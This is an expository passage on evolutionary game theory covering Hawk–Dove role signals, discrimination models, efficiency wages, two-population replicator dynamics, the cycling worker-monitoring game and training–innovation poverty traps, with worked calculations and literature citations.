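Animals can misjudge their roles, however. In the earlier Hawk–Dove game, suppose that two opponents both take themselves for the owner, or both for the intruder, with probability ρ. Residents ignore roles and play Hawk half the time. Mutants play Hawk with probability 1/2 + a when they think they are the owner and 1/2 + b when they think they are the intruder. All strategies tie against the residents, and against a mutant a resident earns

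ρ(a² + b²) + 2(1 − ρ)ab

more than another mutant would. If the mutant deviates in one role only, so that b is zero, this is ρa². It is positive for any ρ above zero, so the mutant in Selten's proof no longer succeeds. But a mutant that becomes more aggressive as the owner and equally less aggressive as the intruder (b = −a) still invades if ρ is below 1/2. Random guesses would make the two perceptions coincide exactly half the time. So even a poor signal of who owns the territory is enough to destabilise the mixture, although the original proof no longer applies.

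Recognising roles may also have a cost. Geritz considers animals that incur this cost to learn their role, then play Hawk in one role and Dove in the other. With the payoffs used here, they earn 1 minus the cost against each other, while a mutant that ignores roles earns 1/2 against them. Their strategy is therefore an ESS if the cost is below 1/2.

An observer who cannot see the roles might mistake a pure ESS for a mixed one. If owners play Hawk and intruders play Dove, half of all animals play Hawk, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never fight. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows more generally that, in every game where roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of behaviour an ESS can produce are exactly the strict, symmetric *correlated equilibria*. In these equilibria, players follow linked signals, and each would lose by ignoring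 their own.

Elena Iñarra and Annick Laruelle studied a case between one-population and two-population games, in which individuals can see an opponent's type but not their own. They describe it in *Artificial distinction and real discrimination*, published in Mapping Ignorance. The idea came from an experiment in which researchers marked some chickens on the back of the head. The marked birds suffered more aggression and weighed less. Iñarra and Laruelle modelled this as a Hawk–Dove game with two types of bird that differ only in the mark. Treating both types alike is not evolutionarily stable. The game has two ESSs, one in which marked birds suffer more aggression and one in which unmarked birds do.

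These ESSs can be partly mixed. *Effects of heterogeneity on cancer* (Laruelle, Rocha and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact formula and applies it to competing tumour cells. With the Hawk–Dove payoffs used here and 101 birds, 81 of them marked, one ESS is to attack a marked bird with probability 5/8 and never attack an unmarked one.

Suppose a bird doesn't know whether it is marked. If its opponent is marked, 80 of the 100 birds other than the opponent are marked, so the bird expects an attack with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 1/2 and is indifferent between Hawk and Dove. If its opponent is unmarked, 81 of those 100 are marked, so the probability of an attack is slightly above 1/2 and Dove is better. The mixture can resist invasion because two marked birds sometimes meet, so mutants that treat marked birds differently can be treated the same way by other mutants. This cannot happen between a firm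 and a worker. The advantage of playing Dove against unmarked birds comes from a difference of one bird in a hundred. In an infinite population, this advantage vanishes and the strategy is only neutrally stable.

*Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games* (Laruelle and Rocha, 2022) extends the model to any number of types. In symmetric equilibria, unequal treatment arises only in games like Hawk–Dove, where each player does better by doing the opposite of the other, and not in coordination games. There are at most three levels of treatment, because the probability of a given action towards a type can only be zero, one or a single value in between. The model does not suit employment, where both sides know who the employer is, though it might suit partners in a start-up who notice each other's background but not how others see their own.

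### When firms compete with firms and workers with workers

The premise about payoffs is much harder to defend for labour markets. Firms compete for the same workers and customers, and workers compete for the same jobs. A skill may also be worth less when many people have it. A mutant worker can then affect other workers' payoffs without playing against them, which can make payoffs unequal where Selten's proof needs them to be equal.

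How strong such effects must be depends on the game. In the mixed equilibrium of the training game, half of workers train and 60% of firms innovate. Let d be the amount by which the share of trained workers exceeds one half, and g the amount by which the share of innovative firms exceeds 60%. Suppose that the payoff from training falls by kd because skilled workers compete for the same jobs, and that the payoff from innovating falls by kg because innovative firms compete for the same customers. The equilibrium shares do not change, but the residents' advantages become

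- d(kd − 5g) among workers, and
- g(kg − 8d) among firms.

The two-species condition requires at least one of these to be positive in every nearby state. If only workers deviate, g is zero and competition puts resident workers ahead by kd². Invasion is a risk when both populations deviate in the same direction, because training and innovation make each other more profitable. If d and g are both positive, mutants do at least as well as residents in both populations when kd ≤ 5g and kg ≤ 8d. Both inequalities can hold only if k² ≤ 40, so the mixed state is a two-species ESS when k is above about 6.3.

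When k = 7, each extra 10% of workers who train lowers the payoff from training by 0.7, while each extra 10% of firms that innovate raises the advantage of training by only 0.5. The two strict equilibria disappear. If all workers trained and all firms innovated, a skilled worker would earn 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, less than the 3 an unskilled worker would get. If no workers trained and no firms innovated, a worker who trained would earn −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 instead of 2. The mixed state, which met none of the definitions before, is now the only equilibrium and is stable.

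The monitoring game needs much less competition. Mutant firms and mutant workers never both gain at the same time, so any amount of competition within both populations makes the mixed state a two-species ESS, as in the earlier example with side jobs. Effects within a population can also make the mixed state easier to invade. For example, if shirking becomes easier when more colleagues shirk, extra shirkers earn more than resident workers even if firms do not change.

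Dubey and colleagues report that a mixed state is a two-species ESS exactly when, for some positive weight r, the workers' advantage plus r times the firms' advantage is positive in every other state. In the training game, r = 5/8 works for every k above 6.3, whereas adding the payoffs without a weight requires k to be above 6.5. The two-species condition thus doesn't require comparing firms' money with workers' well-being, because changing the units of one side only changes r. The same weight can be used to prove that the state is asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics, because the relative entropy of the worker population plus r times that of the firm population falls over time.

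*Wage Heterogeneity as Another Worker Discipline Device* (da Silveira and Lima, 2026) presents a model in which competition between firms produces a stable mixture, with some firms paying the competitive wage and others paying an *efficiency wage*, a higher wage that gets more effort from workers. Firms paying the efficiency wage cannot observe effort perfectly, but their workers fear losing a well-paid job. These firms also incur a cost to find out what others pay, and this cost varies from firm to firm. There is no unemployment, since firms paying the competitive wage hire everyone else.

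The efficiency wage has to be a fixed multiple of the average wage that firms offer, because this average represents a worker's prospects elsewhere. Suppose the efficiency wage must be 25% above the average. When hardly any firm pays it, it is 25% above the competitive wage. When 40% of firms pay it, workers have better alternatives, so it must be 50% above the competitive wage, and when 60% pay it, it must be twice the competitive wage. Paying the efficiency wage therefore becomes less profitable as more firms do it.

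Firms compare profits and tend to copy whichever strategy is more common. If x is the share of firms that pay the efficiency wage, it changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2H − 1),

where H is the probability that the extra profit from the efficiency wage covers a randomly chosen firm's information cost. H falls as x rises, and the share is steady when H is 1/2. If the gain in effort is large enough relative to the median information cost, da Silveira and Lima show that there is exactly one stable state, in which both kinds of firm coexist. A market where every firm pays the competitive wage is unstable, because a few firms that switch to the efficiency wage will attract imitators. A market where every firm pays the efficiency wage cannot arise. With full employment and equal wages everywhere, a dismissed worker would lose nothing.

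In Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's efficiency-wage model, the threat of unemployment keeps workers from shirking. In this model, the wage gap does so instead. Because workers' effort follows a fixed formula and only firms learn, this model is in effect a game within one population of firms. The mixture is therefore stable for the same reason as in Hawk–Dove and does not contradict Selten's theorem. Evidence of lasting pay gaps between similar workers motivates this model but does not test it.

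A stable mixture need not be an equilibrium if people also copy members of another population. Cabo and García-González study two groups who decide whether to comply with a social norm, and who interact with and imitate members of both groups. One group, the "Sanchos", always earns more by defecting, while the other, the "Quixotes", gets more satisfaction from complying. In one example with groups of equal size, the population settles where all Quixotes and 14% of Sanchos comply. A Sancho then earns about 5.7 by complying and 11.8 by defecting, but a complying Quixote gets 12.7. Defecting Sanchos who see this higher payoff copy the Quixotes, not knowing that complying will earn them less. Workers and firms cannot copy each other because they have different choices, but small firms might copy large ones whose costs they do not share.

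### When a tie counts as an invasion

A mutant that only ties with residents has no advantage that would make it spread, so one could require neutral stability, a weaker condition, instead. The monitoring game's mixed equilibrium meets even this condition only for particular payoffs.

Ties also matter in practice because one population can drift without affecting its own payoffs and still give the other a reason to change. Suppose the share of shirkers drifts from 25% to 30%. Shirking and working still earn the same while half of firms monitor, so workers have no incentive to return to 25%. But a firm now earns 0.4 by monitoring and 0.2 by not monitoring, so firms start switching to monitoring.

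Exact ties are rare in practice, however, because payoffs vary. Harsanyi showed that when payoffs fluctuate, almost every mixed equilibrium approximates a strict one, which seems to conflict with Selten's result. Suppose that each day a worker's cost of effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, a firm's cost of monitoring is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and each side knows only its own cost. In equilibrium, a worker works when effort costs less than about 2.05, and a firm monitors when monitoring costs less than about 1.00. On any day about 25% of workers shirk and 51% of firms monitor, almost as in the mixed equilibrium. But nobody randomises, and a worker who always shirks now earns about 0.06 less on average than one who follows the equilibrium rule.

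Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, reconcile the two results by looking at the size of the invasion barrier. When variation in payoffs is important and players identify roles unreliably, states close to a mixed equilibrium have high barriers and are likely to persist. When payoffs hardly vary and roles are clear, the barriers are low.

In the example, workers who always shirk do better than those who follow the residents' rule once about 4% of firms are mutants that never monitor. If the costs vary five times as much, between 1.5 and 2.5 for effort and between 0.5 and 1.5 for monitoring, the threshold rises to about 16%. Since firms and workers rarely confuse their roles, a stable share of shirkers in this game would have to depend mainly on real differences in costs.

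All these arguments compare average payoffs, which people may not know. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, study two populations playing Hawk–Dove against each other. Earlier work found that from almost any starting point, one population ends up playing Hawk and the other Dove. But if people occasionally revise their choice after observing only a few past interactions, both populations can instead settle into a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves, even though Hawks then often fight each other. A few observations can easily favour the strategy that is worse on average, so a tie in average payoffs no longer means people are equally likely to choose either strategy.

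## Replicator dynamics with two populations

Selten's theorem rules out a mixed ESS for firms and workers, but it doesn't show how the shares change once they have moved away from a mixed equilibrium. To work that out, we need one replicator equation for each population.

Schuster, Sigmund and Hofbauer (1981), in *Selfregulation of behaviour in animal societies*, analysed dynamics of this kind for contests between two animal populations. If x lists the shares of workers using each strategy and y the shares of firms, the equations, in the notation of Tuyls and colleagues, are

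dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy] and dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy].

A worker who uses strategy i expects a payoff of (Ay)ᵢ, and the average payoff among workers is xᵀAy. Each strategy therefore competes only with others in its own population, but its payoff depends only on the strategies used in the other population. The derivations from imitation still work, with workers copying workers and firms copying firms.

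When each side has two strategies, two numbers describe the whole state. Suppose a share p of workers train and a share q of firms innovate. The payoff from training exceeds the workers' average by (1 − p) times the difference between training and not training, which is 5q − 3. The same step for firms gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 3) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(8p − 4).

The state is a point in a square, with p on one axis and q on the other. The corners are the pure states. Whether p rises or falls depends only on q, and vice versa.

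### Why only strict equilibria attract

In a two-population game, a single state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equations exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Cressman and Apaloo contrast this with one-population games, where an attracting state need not be an ESS.

One half of the theorem, that strict equilibria are stable, is easy to prove. Near a strict equilibrium, every other strategy earns less than the equilibrium strategy by at least some fixed amount, so its share shrinks exponentially. When nearly all workers train and nearly all firms innovate, the share of untrained workers shrinks at a rate of about 2, which is the payoff a worker loses by not training. The share of non-innovative firms shrinks at a rate of about 4, which is the payoff a firm loses by not innovating.

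For the other half, first consider a pure equilibrium with a tie. In an earlier example, a firm and a worker each get 1 unless both use their second strategy, in which case each gets 0. Suppose everyone uses the first strategy until 10% of workers and 5% of firms switch to the second. Both groups of mutants shrink because they sometimes meet each other. But as the mutant firms disappear, the share of mutant workers stops falling, and about 5.3% of workers stay on the second strategy permanently. Dubey and colleagues show that in games of this form only one path leads back to the original state. Similarly, if only one population mixes at an equilibrium, its strategies stay tied however their shares change, so nothing restores the original mixture.

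That leaves states in which both populations mix. Replace p with its log odds, v = ln[p/(1 − p)], and q with w = ln[q/(1 − q)]. Log odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the inside of the square becomes an unbounded plane. The equations of the training game become

dv/dt = 5q − 3 and dw/dt = 8p − 4.

The speed of v depends only on q, and hence only on w, so over a short time all states with the same w move sideways by the same distance. A patch of states slides like a pushed deck of cards, which changes its shape but not its area. The vertical movement also preserves area, so the area of any patch stays constant. A mixed state therefore cannot attract everything around it, because a small disc of states would have to shrink towards a point and lose its area.

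The argument works for any number of strategies. The logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, and that difference depends only on the other population. In Hawk–Dove within a single population, by contrast, the log odds of playing Hawk change at the rate 1 − 2h, where h is the share of Hawks. This rate falls as h rises, so h moves toward one half from either side.

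Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin discovered that these equations preserve volume, according to *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, compared the equations with Hamiltonian systems, which physicists use to describe motion without friction. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, explain that no attractor, whether a single state or a larger set, can lie wholly in the interior of the state space, and that every attractor contains at least one pure state.

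Part of the theorem holds for any dynamic in which strategies that earn more than their population's average grow and those that earn less shrink. Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that under any such dynamic, a pure state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Ruling out mixed states requires stronger assumptions, because that part of the proof relies on the preserved volume.

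### Dominance, saddles and cycles

The signs of four payoff differences determine how a two-by-two game behaves. Two of them belong to each population and compare the payoffs of its two strategies, first when everyone in the other population uses their first strategy and then when everyone there uses their second. Leaving ties aside, there are three cases.

| Payoff differences | Behaviour under replicator dynamics | Example |
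|---|---|---|
| In at least one population, the same strategy is better both times | That population adopts its dominant strategy and the other adopts the best reply | Monitoring game with a monitoring cost of 5 |
| The better strategy changes in both populations, and both gain by matching or both by mismatching | The mixed equilibrium is a saddle, and almost every path ends at one of two strict equilibria | Training game |
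| The better strategy changes in both populations, and one gains by matching while the other gains by mismatching | Paths circle the mixed equilibrium | Monitoring game with a monitoring cost of 1 |

"Matching" here means pairing the two populations' first strategies with each other and their second strategies with each other. If monitoring cost 5, which is more than the wage of 4 it can save, no firm would monitor and all workers would end up shirking.

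A *saddle* is a rest point that paths approach along one line and leave in almost every other direction. A *centre* is a rest point surrounded by closed curves. Dubey and colleagues calculate that the two eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium are always a number and its negative. If they are real, the equilibrium is a saddle. If they are imaginary, small deviations neither grow nor shrink, and the equilibrium is a centre. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) uses the same signs to sort all two-by-two games.

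### The monitoring game's cycle

Let u be the share of workers who shirk and m the share of firms that monitor. With the payoffs given earlier, shirking earns 2 − 4m more than working, and monitoring earns 4u − 1 more than not monitoring. Therefore

du/dt = u(1 − u)(2 − 4m) and dm/dt = m(1 − m)(4u − 1).

All four corners are saddles, because at each one side would gain by switching strategies and the other would lose by switching. The only other rest point is the mixed equilibrium, at u = 1/4 and m = 1/2.

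Suppose that a quarter of workers shirk but only 26% of firms monitor.

1. Shirking pays 2.96, well above 2, so it spreads. Once more than a quarter of workers shirk, monitoring pays too and starts to rise. When half of firms monitor, half of workers are shirking.
2. Shirking now pays less than working and declines. There are still enough shirkers to make monitoring worthwhile, so it keeps rising, to 74%.
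3. Fewer than a quarter of workers now shirk, and firms start to save money by not monitoring. More than half of them still monitor, however, so shirking continues to fall, to 8%.
4. With fewer than half of firms monitoring, shirking pays again. It climbs back to a quarter while monitoring falls to 26%, and the cycle starts over.

The path returns exactly to its starting point because one quantity never changes. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and puts each variable on its own side:

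(4u − 1)/[u(1 − u)] du = (2 − 4m)/[m(1 − m)] dm.

The left side equals [3/(1 − u) − 1/u] du and the right side equals [2/m − 2/(1 − m)] dm. Integrating both and collecting the logarithms shows that

H = u(1 − u)³m²(1 − m)²

is constant along every path. H is largest at the mixed equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges of the square, so the curves on which it takes a given value are closed loops around the equilibrium.

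H is closely related to the measure used to prove that an ESS is stable in one population. The logarithm of H equals a constant minus four times the sum of the two populations' relative entropies from equilibrium. In a single population, the distance from an ESS falls steadily. With two populations, one moves closer to its equilibrium mix exactly as fast as the other moves away from its own, because the residents' advantages among workers and among firms add up to zero.

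*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (2026), a model of ethics in the pharmaceutical industry, derives a conserved quantity of the same form. It also points out that areas measured in the shares themselves are not constant, but become constant if one rescales time by a factor that depends on the state. This rescaling is an alternative to using log odds.

For small cycles, the period follows from the equations near equilibrium. Write a for the deviation of u from 1/4 and b for the deviation of m from 1/2. Then approximately

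da/dt = −(3/4)b and db/dt = a.

Both deviations oscillate with frequency √(3/4) ≈ 0.87, so a full cycle takes 2π/0.87, or about 7.3 units of time. Larger cycles take longer. The cycle just described, in which shirking ranges from 8% to 50%, takes about 7.8 units. If shirking peaks at 90%, the cycle takes about 13 units, because the populations spend much of the time near the edges, where one of the strategies is rare and there are few people to copy it from.

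### Averages over a cycle

Although the shares never settle, their averages over a full cycle equal their Nash equilibrium values. The log odds of monitoring change at the rate 4u − 1 and return to the same value at the end of a cycle. The average of 4u − 1 is therefore zero, so the average share of shirkers is 1/4. The same reasoning applied to the log odds of shirking gives an average monitoring rate of 1/2. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* uses this argument for larger games, where it applies to paths that stay away from the edges.

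Average payoffs over a cycle also match those at the mixed equilibrium. At any moment, the average worker earns 2 + u(2 − 4m). The second term averages zero over a cycle because it is the rate of change of −ln(1 − u), which returns to its starting value. Workers therefore average 2 and, by a similar calculation, firms average 0.5. A researcher with only long-run averages could not distinguish a cycling economy from one at its mixed equilibrium.

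The average shirking rate therefore still has the odd property of not depending on workers' payoffs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, study the same equations for citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may catch them. The average crime rate does not depend on the penalty, but the size of the cycle does. One calculation has ten citizens per inspector, with half of the citizens offending and half of the inspectors inspecting at the start. A very high penalty then makes crime peak close to 100%, because it lowers the equilibrium inspection rate far below the starting rate. The populations therefore begin further from equilibrium and swing more widely.

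These oscillations follow a loop set by the starting point, and if a disturbance moves the populations to a different loop, they stay on it. Ishikawa and Fontanari call the oscillations stable limit cycles, but a limit cycle in the usual sense attracts nearby paths. Biggar and Shames prove that in games with this cyclic structure, a series of tiny, widely spaced jumps can carry the populations from any state to any other. The mixed equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, since small deviations lead to small cycles, but small disturbances can accumulate and move the populations far from it.

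### Hawk–Dove between two populations

In a single population, Hawk–Dove always settles at half Hawks and half Doves if both are present at the start. Now suppose that two populations play the same game and that every contest is between a member of one and a member of the other. Let h and k be the shares of Hawks in the two populations. A Hawk earns 1 − 2k more than a Dove in the first population and 1 − 2h more in the second, so

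dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2k) and dk/dt = k(1 − k)(1 − 2h).

If h and k start equal, they stay equal, and both approach one half as in the one-population equation. But any difference between them grows. Suppose 51% of the first population and 49% of the second are Hawks. Hawks do slightly better than Doves in the first population, which faces fewer Hawks, and slightly worse in the second. Hawks therefore spread in the first population and decline in the second. After about 11 units of time, 99% of the first population and 1% of the second are Hawks.

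With two populations, the half-and-half state is a saddle instead of an attractor, although the payoffs are the same. Almost every starting point leads to one of the two strict equilibria, in which one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves. Fights then disappear, and the average payoff rises from 1/2 to 1, but the Hawks get 2 and the Doves get nothing. The population that starts with more Hawks becomes the all-Hawk one.

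A single population cannot specialise like this because when Hawks become too common, they meet each other more often and do worse than Doves. Contests within each population can restore this correction when there are two populations. Suppose a share r of each animal's contests are with members of its own population. Near the half-and-half state, the gap between the populations grows if r is below 1/2 and closes if r is above 1/2. Cressman and Apaloo describe a similar pattern for two species that compete for two habitats. Both species can spread stably over both habitats if crowding by an animal's own species affects it strongly enough compared with crowding by the other species. Otherwise, at least one species ends up in a single habitat.

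### How much depends on the replicator equation

The monitoring game's closed loops exist because two effects cancel exactly, and a small change in how people adjust can stop them from cancelling. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point this out for an equation closely related to the replicator equation. Changing the payoffs leaves the loops closed, but they can become inward or outward spirals if a strategy's growth also depends even slightly on its own share.

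One such change divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff. Dubey and colleagues show that a mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable under this *payoff-adjusted* replicator equation. In the monitoring game, for example, when shirking has a higher payoff than working, additional shirkers raise the workers' average payoff, which slows the growth of shirking. When shirking has a lower payoff, they reduce the average and so speed up its decline. Monitoring affects the firms' average payoff in the same way. Areas measured in log odds now shrink, and the populations spiral slowly into the mixed equilibrium.

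This result depends on the level of payoffs as well as on differences between them. Near the equilibrium, the average payoff is about 2 for workers and 0.5 for firms. If everyone also received a fixed income of 100, dividing by the average would have nearly the same effect at every moment, and the spiral would be almost indistinguishable from a closed loop. There is no obvious reason why workers would imitate one another less if they were all richer, so the result is weak evidence that a labour market would settle.

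Under *best-reply dynamics*, a small random share of each population revises its choice at each moment, and instead of imitating others, these players calculate which strategy currently pays more and adopt it. *A new class of Hamiltonian flows with random-walk behavior* (2009) reports that paths spiral into the equilibrium when a two-by-two game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The monitoring game isn't zero-sum, but it has the same best replies as a zero-sum game, so its paths also spiral in. The sum of what an average worker and an average firm could gain by switching to their better strategies falls by 63% in every unit of time, and it is zero only at the Nash equilibrium.

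People may also make mistakes, more often when the two strategies pay almost the same. Under a smoothed version of best-reply dynamics, those who revise shirk with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(2 − 4m)/η)),

where η measures how error-prone they are, and firms choose whether to monitor by the same rule with 4u − 1 in place of 2 − 4m. The populations then spiral to a point near the mixed equilibrium. If η is 0.1, about 25.3% of workers shirk and 52.7% of firms monitor. If η is 0.5, the shares are about 30% and 60%.

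Other changes push the populations away from the mixed equilibrium. If everyone revises their strategy at the same moments, the populations overshoot, as in rock–paper–scissors. When revisions happen every 0.1 units of time, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows by about 30% with each cycle around it. Shorter intervals slow the growth but never reverse it. An ESS in a single population, by contrast, remains stable if the intervals are short enough.

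Some alternatives to imitation also fail to make the equilibrium attractive. Biggar and Shames cite a proof that mixed equilibria never attract under "follow the regularised leader", a family of learning rules in which players favour the strategies that have earned the most in total so far. The replicator equation belongs to this family.

Whether a strictly dominant strategy survives can depend on the dynamic. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a model in which people score strategies as hypotheses about their opponent, using the logarithms of the opponent's shares instead of the shares themselves. Cyclic games still cycle in this model, but a strictly dominant strategy always dies out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more, everyone ends up cooperating. They intend the model to describe planning and belief, so it has little bearing on workers who copy better-paid colleagues,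 but it shows that strategies with higher payoffs don't win under every rule called "evolutionary".

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) survey many of these alternatives in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, regard the replicator equation as the natural choice in biology, where payoffs measure reproduction, but expect that social and economic applications may need other rules. The order of the four steps in the monitoring game is a more dependable prediction than how the swings change over time, because the order is the same under all the rules above that favour the better-paid strategy. Whether the swings shrink, persist or grow depends on details of behaviour that are not in the payoff table but that laboratory experiments can help to determine.

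### Can an oscillation be evolutionarily stable?

Some populations seem to oscillate permanently. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three throat colours whose frequencies rise and fall in a rock–paper–scissors pattern. *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2024) therefore proposes extending evolutionary stability from single states to whole cycles.

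A "two-species heterogeneity stable orbit" generalises the two-species ESS to a cycle that repeats after a fixed number of generations. Payoffs at each point of the cycle are weighted by the probability that two random members of a population are of different types. This weighting matters because selection can change a population quickly only when it is varied. The proposal links cycles that meet the resulting condition to asymptotically stable cycles.

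The monitoring game's loops do not meet the 2024 definition, which uses discrete generations and covers games in which members of the same population also interact. The 2024 paper does not extend Selten's definition to cycles in games without such interactions, because every cycle in those games consists of mixed states and Selten's ESS cannot be mixed. A cycle that resists disturbance should also pull the populations back when they are displaced, and the monitoring game's loops do not do this under the replicator equation.

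### When stability implies an ESS

When two populations interact only with each other, the asymptotically stable states of the replicator equation are the same states that meet Selten's definition of an ESS. The table uses "ESS" in Selten's sense, which applies to strategies that depend on a player's role.

| State | ESS | Asymptotically stable | Lyapunov stable | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
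| Training game, all train and innovate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring game, mixed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-population Hawk–Dove, half Hawks in each | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring game, all work and no firm monitors | No | No | No | No |

The first two columns always agree in such games because each property holds exactly when the state is a strict equilibrium. Lyapunov stability is a weaker condition. The monitoring game's mixed state, which is also a Nash–Pareto pair, is Lyapunov stable, but the saddle in Hawk–Dove is not. Both states are Nash equilibria.

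One can therefore infer an ESS from asymptotic stability if the populations follow the replicator equation, each strategy's payoff depends only on what the other population does, and the stable object is a single state. If the state is pure, Ritzberger and Weibull's result lets us replace the replicator equation with any dynamic that favours above-average strategies. If the state is mixed, its stability is evidence that one of the three conditions fails. In a labour market that keeps returning to 25% shirkers, for example, firms and workers may be following a smoothed best-reply rule, or workers may be affecting one another's payoffs.

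Effects within a population can also separate the two concepts. Suppose that shirking becomes easier as more colleagues shirk, so that its payoff rises by u − 1/4, while monitoring becomes more expensive as more firms do it, so that its payoff falls by 2(m − 1/2). The mixed state remains an equilibrium and is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, but it is not even a two-species ESS, because extra shirkers earn more than the residents. It is stable only because firms respond quickly enough, and would be unstable if workers revised their behaviour three times as fast as firms. A two-species ESS remains stable whatever the relative speeds of the two populations. To infer an ESS from a steady share of shirkers, one must therefore also know how the two sides adjust and whom their choices affect.

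## Firms that innovate and workers who train

Of the three workplace games, only the training game has two states that attract nearby ones, so where an economy ends up depends on where it starts. Elvio Accinelli, Edgar Sánchez Carrera and several co-authors have used games of this form to explain poverty traps, poor states that perpetuate themselves. The economic idea is older. In *Complementariedades dinámicas, eficiencia y equilibrio de Nash*, Accinelli, London and colleagues credit Stephen Redding with a 1996 model in which low education and low innovation sustain each other. The evolutionary versions also describe how the shares of trained workers and innovative firms change when people imitate one another.

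### Wages, premia and costs behind the payoffs

Sánchez Carrera derives the payoffs from wages, costs and revenues. A worker who trains pays for the training herself and then earns a higher salary at any firm. An innovative firm pays for research and gives its workers a premium, larger for skilled workers, at the end of the contract. The firm sees a worker's qualifications when it hires her, but she learns only at the end whether the firm innovates. She therefore has to decide whether to train based on how common innovative firms are.

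The following values produce the training game.

| | Skilled worker | Unskilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4 | 2 |
| Premium from an innovative firm | 6 | 1 |
| Training cost | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue she brings an innovative firm | 22 | 7 |
| Revenue she brings a non-innovative firm | 10 | 8 |

Innovating costs a firm 2. A skilled worker at an innovative firm gets 4 + 6 − 5 = 5, and the firm keeps 22 − 4 − 6 − 2 = 10. An unskilled worker there gets 2 + 1 = 3, and the firm keeps 7 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 2. A non-innovative firm pays no premium and keeps 6 with either kind of worker.

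Training and innovation are *strategic complements*: each brings a higher return when the other is more common. In the model, a worker is better off training if her firm innovates but not otherwise, and a firm is better off innovating if its worker is skilled but not otherwise. These four conditions, which the training game meets, guarantee two strict equilibria. Accinelli, Bazzano and colleagues add a fifth condition in *Nash Equilibrium in Evolutionary Competitive Models of Firms and Workers*, that firms earn more when both sides invest than when neither does (10 against 6). Without it, firms might prefer the equilibrium that is worse for workers. Sánchez Carrera also assumes that training costs more than the skilled salary, so nobody would train without hope of a premium.

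### The two thresholds

Training raises a worker's salary by 2 wherever she works and her premium by 5 if the firm innovates. If a share y of firms innovate, it adds 2 + 5y to her expected income and costs 5, so it pays when

y > (5 − 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.6.

A firm pays the same salary whether or not it innovates, so salaries don't affect its decision. With a skilled worker, innovating adds 12 to revenue and costs 6 for the premium and 2 for research, a net gain of 4. With an unskilled worker, it reduces revenue by 1 and costs 1 for the premium and 2 for research, a net loss of 4. If a share x of workers are skilled, innovation pays when 4x > 4(1 − x), or x > 0.5.

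Sánchez Carrera's first formula for the firms' threshold agrees with this, but a later formula in the same dissertation doesn't follow from his payoff table. It uses an innovative firm's revenue from a skilled worker instead of its revenue from an unskilled one, reverses the sign of the premium and omits the cost of innovating. With the values above it gives −1.875, which cannot be a share of workers. The error also affects his policy advice, because he uses this formula to recommend a premium for unskilled workers. With the same values, the recommended premium would be −14, which amounts to a fine.

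### Which economies escape

Earlier sections wrote p and q for the shares now called x and y. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the replicator equations are

x′ = x(1 − x)(5y − 3) and y′ = y(1 − y)(8x − 4).

There are five rest points. The two strict equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are *sinks*, which all nearby paths approach. The two corners where one side invests and the other doesn't are *sources*, which all nearby paths leave, because each side gains by switching. The fifth is the saddle at (0.5, 0.6). Sánchez Carrera finds the same pattern for general payoffs.

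If more than half of workers are skilled and more than 60% of firms innovate, both shares rise until all workers are skilled and all firms innovate. If both shares are below their thresholds, both fall to zero. If only one share is above its threshold, that share falls while the other rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses its threshold first.

An exact dividing line follows from the method used for the monitoring game's cycles, which shows that

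x⁴(1 − x)⁴ / [y³(1 − y)²]

stays constant along every path. At the saddle it equals about 0.113. Two curves with this value cross there. One climbs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and consists of the paths that leave the saddle. The other descends from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and consists of the paths that end at the saddle. The descending curve separates the two basins of attraction.

| Share of workers who are skilled | Share of innovative firms needed to escape |
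|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 80% | 21% |

In an economy where 80% of workers are skilled but only 30% of firms innovate, training doesn't pay at first, and the skilled share falls to 72%. By then 60% of firms innovate, so training starts to pay and both shares rise to 100%. If only 20% of firms innovate at the start, that share climbs to 49%, but the skilled share meanwhile falls to 50%. Innovation then stops paying, and both shares fall to zero.

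The literature usually describes the condition for escape as a threshold number of innovative firms, as Accinelli, London and Sánchez Carrera do in *A Model of Imitative Behavior in the Population of Firms and Workers*. In *On the Strategic Complementarity of Skilled Workers and Technological Innovation*, Accinelli, García and colleagues (2023) argue that development requires minimum levels of both skills and technology. In the training game, the minimum for each depends on the level of the other. An economy with 30% innovative firms, half the workers' threshold, can escape if enough of its workers are skilled.

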